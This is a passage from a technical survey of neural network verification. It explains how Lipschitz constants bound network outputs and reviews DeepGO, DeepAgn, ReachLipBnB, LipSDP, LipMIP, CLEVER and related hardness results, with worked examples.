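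The most reliable way to handle floating-point error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to include the network's own rounding errors in the analysis. DeepPoly accounts for rounding, and PyRAT's developers describe its analysis as sound under floating point when it runs on a CPU. Lomuscio and Maganti instead allowed small deviations in the equations between layers, totalling at most 10⁻⁶ for most problems. This covers some rounding, but errors in a large network can exceed that fixed allowance. A simpler precaution is to prove the property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

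Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, since one can run the network on them. The 2026 competition did this in a fixed software environment and required the input to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

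## Lipschitz constants in reachability analysis

The relaxations and exact methods described so far propagate values through the network layer by layer. Another approach evaluates the network at one input and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the output can change for nearby inputs. This bound is sound only if the constant is large enough.

### Global and local constants

A number K is a Lipschitz constant of f on a set X if

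‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in X.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) allows a different norm on each side of the Lipschitz inequality, so a constant is hard to interpret without its norms. The constant is global if X contains every possible input and local if X is a smaller set, such as the input box. The exact constant is the smallest valid K, and any larger K is also valid.

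For a network with one output, the exact Lipschitz constant on a box is the size of the largest gradient among the affine regions that the box overlaps. It can't be larger because, along the straight line between two points x and x′ in the box, the output changes in each region by at most the size of the gradient times the length of the line in that region, and these lengths add up to the distance from x to x′.

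The input norm determines how to measure the gradient. For L-infinity distances, the measure is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for Euclidean distances, it is the gradient's ordinary length. The resulting Lipschitz constants can differ greatly. For example, the sum of 3,072 inputs, divided by √3,072, has a Euclidean constant of 1 but an L-infinity constant of about 55.

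### Existence, validity and size

Every ReLU network has a finite global Lipschitz constant because it has finitely many affine regions. To bound the outputs, a Lipschitz method also needs a number at least as large as the exact constant, and the bound is useful only if that number is small. In the ten-layer linear network used earlier to show how interval errors grow, the exact L-infinity constant is 32, while multiplying the layer norms gives a valid upper bound of 1,024, which is 32 times too large.

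The methods DeepGO, DeepAgn and ReachLipBnB, described below, all need a valid K. Interval, triangle and joint relaxations do not, and neither does integer programming. Interval propagation can even bound a step function, which has no finite constant because it jumps. (The duality theorem of Salman and colleagues does assume finite constants, but for the functions that enclose each activation, not for the network.)

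### The example network around the origin

The example network outputs 0 at the origin, and every input in the square lies within an L-infinity distance of 1 of it. The output therefore stays within [−K, K].

The simplest valid K is the product of the layers' norms. The L-infinity norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 2 for the first layer and 1 + 2 = 3 for the second. The ReLUs contribute a factor of 1 because they never increase a distance, so the product is 6.

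The four affine regions have gradients (3, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (0, 0). The absolute values of each gradient's entries add up to 4, 2, 4 and 0, respectively, so the exact constant is 4. In the Euclidean norm, the longest gradient is (3, −1), with length √10, and the corners of the square are √2 from the origin.

| Constant | K | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, product of norms | 6 | [−6, 6] |
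| L-infinity, exact | 4 | [−4, 4] |
| Euclidean, exact | 3.16 | [−4.47, 4.47] |
| True range | | [0, 4] |

The exact L-infinity constant proves y ≤ 4, which the triangle relaxation could not do. But computing the constant required the same four regions that gave the exact range directly. The lower bound of −4 is loose because a Lipschitz bound is symmetric about the value at the centre.

The bound from the L-infinity norm product is never tighter than interval propagation on the same box. At each layer, the intervals lie within the distance that the product allows around the values at the centre, and they can be narrower. Here interval propagation gives [0, 6]. A Lipschitz method therefore needs a better constant, another norm, or reuse of one constant on many small boxes to have an advantage.

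A local constant can also be much smaller than the global one. On the box with x₁ in [−0.95, −0.55] and x₂ in [−0.2, 0.2], both ReLUs are inactive, so the local constant is 0 and the bound is exact. The global constant of 4 gives the looser bound [−0.8, 0.8].

### DeepGO in one dimension

Ruan and colleagues built DeepGO on a classical method for finding the minimum of a function from samples and a Lipschitz constant. Suppose w is a function of one input on [a, b]. From the sampled value w(a), the function can fall no faster than slope K to the right, and from w(b) no faster than slope K to the left. The two lines meet at the height

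½(w(a) + w(b)) − ½K(b − a),

which is a lower bound on w over the whole interval. DeepGO samples the function where the lines meet, which splits the interval in two and gives each part its own, higher bound. It then samples at the lowest meeting point again. The lines form a saw-tooth curve below the function. The lowest tooth is a sound lower bound on the minimum, and the lowest sampled value is an upper bound. DeepGO stops when the two differ by at most ε. To find a maximum, it minimises −w.

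For example, fix x₁ = 0 in the example network and let x₂ vary over [−1, 1]. The output is then ReLU(x₂) + 2ReLU(−x₂), a V-shaped function with its minimum of 0 at x₂ = 0. Its exact constant is 2. With K = 3, the search begins as follows:

| Samples | Lower bound | Lowest sampled value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the end points) | −1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 0.17 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.17 |

Ruan and colleagues' proof that the bounds converge to the true minimum is incomplete. It infers convergence from the fact that the lower bounds increase and never exceed the minimum, but such a sequence could converge to a smaller value. A short argument repairs the proof. While the bounds differ by more than ε, every sampled value lies more than ε above the lowest tooth, where the next sample is taken. A line with slope K falls by more than ε only over a distance greater than ε/K, so each new sample is more than ε/K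 from all earlier ones. An interval of length s can contain at most 1 + Ks/ε such samples, so the search must stop.

### Several inputs

For several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another:

min over (x₁, x₂) of w = min over x₁ of φ(x₁), where φ(x₁) = min over x₂ of w(x₁, x₂).

The outer search treats φ as a function of one input, and each sample of φ requires a complete inner search over x₂. This works because φ has the same Lipschitz constant as w. In the example network, φ(x₁) equals 2ReLU(x₁), and its minimum is 0. The inner searches compute φ only to within a tolerance, so the outer bounds must allow for that error. The errors add up across levels, and the total grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

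The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of nested searches. With K = 1, ε = 0.05 and inputs in [0, 1], a single search takes at most 21 samples, but eight nested ones can take 21⁸, about 38 billion, in the worst case. The search usually needs fewer. Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that works on all the one-dimensional searches together and picks the most promising one at each step.

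DeepGO does not encode individual neurons, and inputs that stay fixed do not add to its search. Ruan and colleagues therefore describe its complexity as depending on the number of varying inputs instead of the number of neurons. A larger network still takes longer to run, and it can have a larger Lipschitz constant K, which proportionally increases the number of samples.

### Values between the extremes

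Every value between the true minimum and maximum is an actual output because the network is continuous, and proving this doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. The line segment between an input that attains the minimum and one that attains the maximum stays inside the box, and the output changes continuously along it, so the output passes through every value in between.

The argument applies to one output at a time. With two outputs, the path can go around points, so two values that are each reachable in their own coordinate may not be reachable together. For example, the network of Mao and colleagues in the first section can output 1 in either coordinate but never (1, 1).

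### Experiments from 2018

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Sherlock and Reluplex on six networks with two inputs. DeepGO was 36 times faster than Sherlock on average. On the largest network, DeepGO took 15 seconds on a laptop, while Sherlock took ten minutes on a workstation. Reluplex timed out on four of the six networks.

The comparison is only rough. Ruan and colleagues took the other tools' times from the Sherlock paper and trained their own networks on its data, so the tools did not analyse identical networks. The networks also had two inputs, which is close to the best case for DeepGO.

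They then tested seven convolutional MNIST classifiers with 5 to 19 layers. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and let eight pixels take any value from black to white. One network's confidence in the right answer for an image of a zero was originally 99.95%. DeepGO found that the lowest it could fall was 74.36%, to within the tolerance of 0.05, so no setting of those eight pixels changes the answer. For another network and image, the confidence could fall to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe in every test.

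These tests included deeper networks than other exact verifiers of the time could handle, but only 8 of the 196 pixels could vary. Nested search is infeasible when every pixel can vary, as in the usual robustness problem.

### When K is too small

A smaller K makes DeepGO converge faster, so Ruan and colleagues also propose updating K during the search. They set it to the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that this does not affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the exact Lipschitz constant.

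That holds only if the samples become dense enough to reveal the steepest slope, and the search may stop before then. In the V-shaped example, the two end points have the values 2 and 1, so the slope between them is ½. With η = 2, the rule sets K = 1. The two lines then meet at x₂ = 0.5 at a height of 0.5, which is also the function's value there. The upper and lower bounds agree, so DeepGO reports a minimum of 0.5 with no remaining error, although the true minimum is 0.

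An underestimated K can therefore make the bounds exclude real outputs, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. DeepGO's bounds are sound at every step with a fixed, valid K, but not with the updating rule.

DeepAgn, the successor to DeepGO, makes this problem harder to avoid. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) use the same nested search but treat the network as a black box, with access to its outputs but not its weights. They prove that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, are also Lipschitz continuous on bounded inputs. The proof unrolls the recurrent network into a feed-forward one.

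On four recurrent networks for MNIST, DeepAgn reported average safe radii between 0.32 and 0.62. POPQORN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, certified radii of at most 0.02. DeepAgn also analysed an audio classifier with 8,000 input values, seven of which could vary, and a text reader that combines convolutional and recurrent layers.

DeepAgn uses the same updating rule for K, so its guarantee has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues show the effect in their own test, where K = 0.1 produced a false safe radius. Every K of at least 1 gave the correct radius, and larger values only made the search slower. But without the weights, a user cannot know which values are large enough, because any finite set of outputs is consistent with a network that has a narrow spike between the samples. A black-box method can therefore guarantee its bounds only if a valid K comes from a source other than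 the samples.

### ReachLipBnB

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, combine a Lipschitz constant with branch-and-bound over input boxes. To minimise c·f(x) for a chosen direction c, their method first computes a valid Euclidean constant L from the weights. It then runs the network at the centre of a box, and the lower bound is

c·f(centre) − ½L × (length of the box's diagonal).

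The value at the centre is also an upper bound on the minimum. The method discards boxes that cannot contain the minimum and splits the most promising ones along their longest side. A constant that is valid on the original box is valid on every part of it, so the method does the slow calculation of the constant only once per direction. The search ends because the two bounds on a box differ by at most ε once its diagonal is no longer than 2ε/L.

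Over the whole square, the upper bound on the example network's maximum is 4.47. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0 gives a worse bound of 5.04 on the right half, because the output at the new centre is 1.5 and the diagonal hardly shrinks. ReachLipBnB therefore also keeps the parent box's bound, which still holds for each half. Splitting again at x₂ = 0 leaves four squares and lowers the bound to 4.24. Further splits bring the bound closer to 4 without reaching it, as with interval subdivision.

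The method can also follow a controlled system over time by using the set of states after one step as the input set for the next. Each step adds error, so Entesari and colleagues rotate the boxes to fit the directions in which simulated states spread.

They tested a small controller with two inputs and 15 hidden neurons over five time steps. The table compares the basic method with two variants at a tolerance of 0.001.

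| Variant | Time | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 1.52 s | 8,800 |
| Tighter bounds from splitting each box in advance | 2.38 s | 5,200 |
| Network trained to have a smaller constant | 1.23 s | 2,900 |

The tighter bounds reduced the number of branches, but computing them took more time than the smaller number of branches saved. A smaller Lipschitz constant reduced both the number of branches and the running time. ReachLP, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with input splitting, took 0.89 seconds, and the semidefinite method Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds. Neither has an adjustable tolerance, so the times are not directly comparable. The largest controller in the experiments had six inputs, and Entesari and colleagues intend the method for low-dimensional problems.

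### Computing a valid constant

Norm products are valid and take little compute, but their error can multiply from layer to layer. They extend to other activations by including each activation's steepest slope as a factor. Ruan and colleagues use ½ for the sigmoid, although its slope never exceeds ¼. For a network with ten sigmoid layers, this alone makes the constant about a thousand times larger than necessary.

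The tightness of the product bound also depends on the norm. In the example network, the Euclidean norms of the two layers are √2 and √5, and their product, √10, is exact. The Euclidean product is also exact for the ten-layer linear network, where it equals 32.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes tighter Euclidean constants, and ReachLipBnB relies on it. It compares two runs of the network. Let d be the difference between a ReLU's pre-activations in the two runs, and e the difference between its outputs. The slope between any two points on the ReLU's graph is between 0 and 1, so e lies between 0 and d, and

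e(d − e) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each ReLU a weight t ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

(Δy)² + Σ 2t·e(d − e) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all possible differences, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the input and output. The sum is never negative for two real runs, so (Δy)² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a valid constant. Finding ρ is a semidefinite program, as in the semidefinite relaxations of ReLUs, but it constrains differences between runs instead of the values in one run. A local version first bounds the pre-activations on the input box and then narrows the allowed slopes. For example, a ReLU that is always active has a slope of exactly 1.

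The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has an exact Lipschitz constant of 0, but the norm product gives 2 and LipSDP gives 1. LipSDP's bound is not exact because it constrains each ReLU separately, so one copy can have slope 1 while the other has slope 0. The triangle relaxation similarly allows the two copies to have different outputs.

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP method uses integer programming to compute exact Lipschitz constants for the L1 and L-infinity norms. It uses binary variables to encode the backward pass that computes the gradient, and maximises the size of the gradient over the input set. It can take exponential time, but stopping early still gives a valid upper bound.

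Standard software can return a wrong gradient where a ReLU's pre-activation is exactly zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But PyTorch treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, so it computes a gradient of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that LipMIP is exact for networks whose ReLU boundaries meet only in the generic way, a condition that almost all networks satisfy.

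### How hard the exact constant is

Several results show that no fast method can compute exact constants in general, but they rest on different assumptions.

Some hardness results for Lipschitz constants assume only P ≠ NP. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that the Euclidean constant is NP-hard to compute even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This follows from the NP-hardness of deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can have a positive output. Applying a ReLU to that output adds a second hidden layer, and the resulting function is always zero, with constant 0, exactly when the original output is never positive. An approximation within any fixed factor must distinguish 0 from a positive number, so it would decide whether the original output can be positive.

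The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard to approximate even when the network has only one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) encodes a logic problem with n variables in a one-input network of modest size. The network's Lipschitz constant is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once, and approximating it within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard. Because the constant is exponentially large, the upper bound on the number of samples in DeepGO's one-dimensional search can also grow exponentially with network size.

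Other results assume FPT ≠ W[1]. This conjecture implies that, for some problems, the exponent in the running time must grow with a parameter such as the number of inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for convex networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights of 1. Under the conjecture, the exponent for this problem must also grow with the number of inputs.

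The L-infinity constant is easier to compute for convex networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows how to find it with 2ᵈ linear programs for d inputs. The example network is convex and has no biases, so this amounts to evaluating y at the four corners of the square, where the largest value is 4. The same paper gives a randomised approximation α of the Euclidean constant for convex networks with one hidden layer. The method replaces the neurons with a smaller weighted set whose size depends on d and the tolerance ε but not on the original number of neurons. With high probability, α is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true constant, so (1 + ε)α is probably, but not certainly, a valid Lipschitz constant.

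A third group of results, such as a more precise running-time bound by Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, has lost its support because it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. (Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis independently of OpenAI.)

Jordan and Dimakis also stated their main hardness result under this hypothesis: no polynomial-time method can approximate the L1 or L-infinity constant within a factor almost proportional to the size of the network. The result still holds because later work restates it as NP-hardness. P versus NP remained open in November 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

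A method can still compute valid Lipschitz constants quickly. The results apply only to constants that are guaranteed to be exact or nearly exact, and norm products have no such guarantee.

### Estimates from samples

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates a local Lipschitz constant K from sampled gradients. It draws random inputs in batches, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of K. If the correct logit exceeds another by m, the estimated safe radius is m/K.

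If K were a valid Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two logits, this formula would give a proven radius. With a margin of 2 and a K of 40, for example, the logits could not change order within a distance of 0.05. But CLEVER can underestimate K and so overestimate the radius. Its score is therefore an estimate and not a certificate, although Zhang and colleagues list CLEVER among verification tools.

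A narrow spike shows how sampling fails. The network

1000·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.501)

is zero on [0, 1] except between 0.5 and 0.501, where it rises to 0.5 and falls again. Its exact constant is 1,000. Five hundred random samples miss the spike with a probability of about 61%, and then every sampled gradient is zero. Sampling is still useful for checking how loose a valid constant is, because any gradient found inside an affine region is a lower bound on the exact constant.

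### Layers without a finite global constant

Standard dot-product attention, the central layer in transformer networks, is not Lipschitz continuous, although Ruan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that all known layers used in classification are.

An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products of the items. Consider two items that are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let every weight matrix be 1. The first output is

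(x₁·exp(x₁²) + x₂·exp(x₁x₂)) / (exp(x₁²) + exp(x₁x₂)).

At x₁ = 0, both items have weight ½, and the slope with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4. This slope is 25.5 at x₂ = 10 and grows without limit as x₂ increases, so no global Lipschitz constant exists. The slope is unbounded because x₂ affects the output both as a value in the average and through the weights.

On a bounded set the slope is bounded, so a local constant exists, though it can be large. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, can also have a large constant. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With two values, the first output is 1 if the first value is larger and −1 if it is smaller, so the function jumps where the values are equal. Software usually adds a small number to the variance, which removes the jump, but if that number is 10⁻⁵, the slope there is still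 about 316.

A Lipschitz method for such a network must therefore use local constants. To compute them layer by layer, it must first bound the inputs to each attention layer, for example with intervals.
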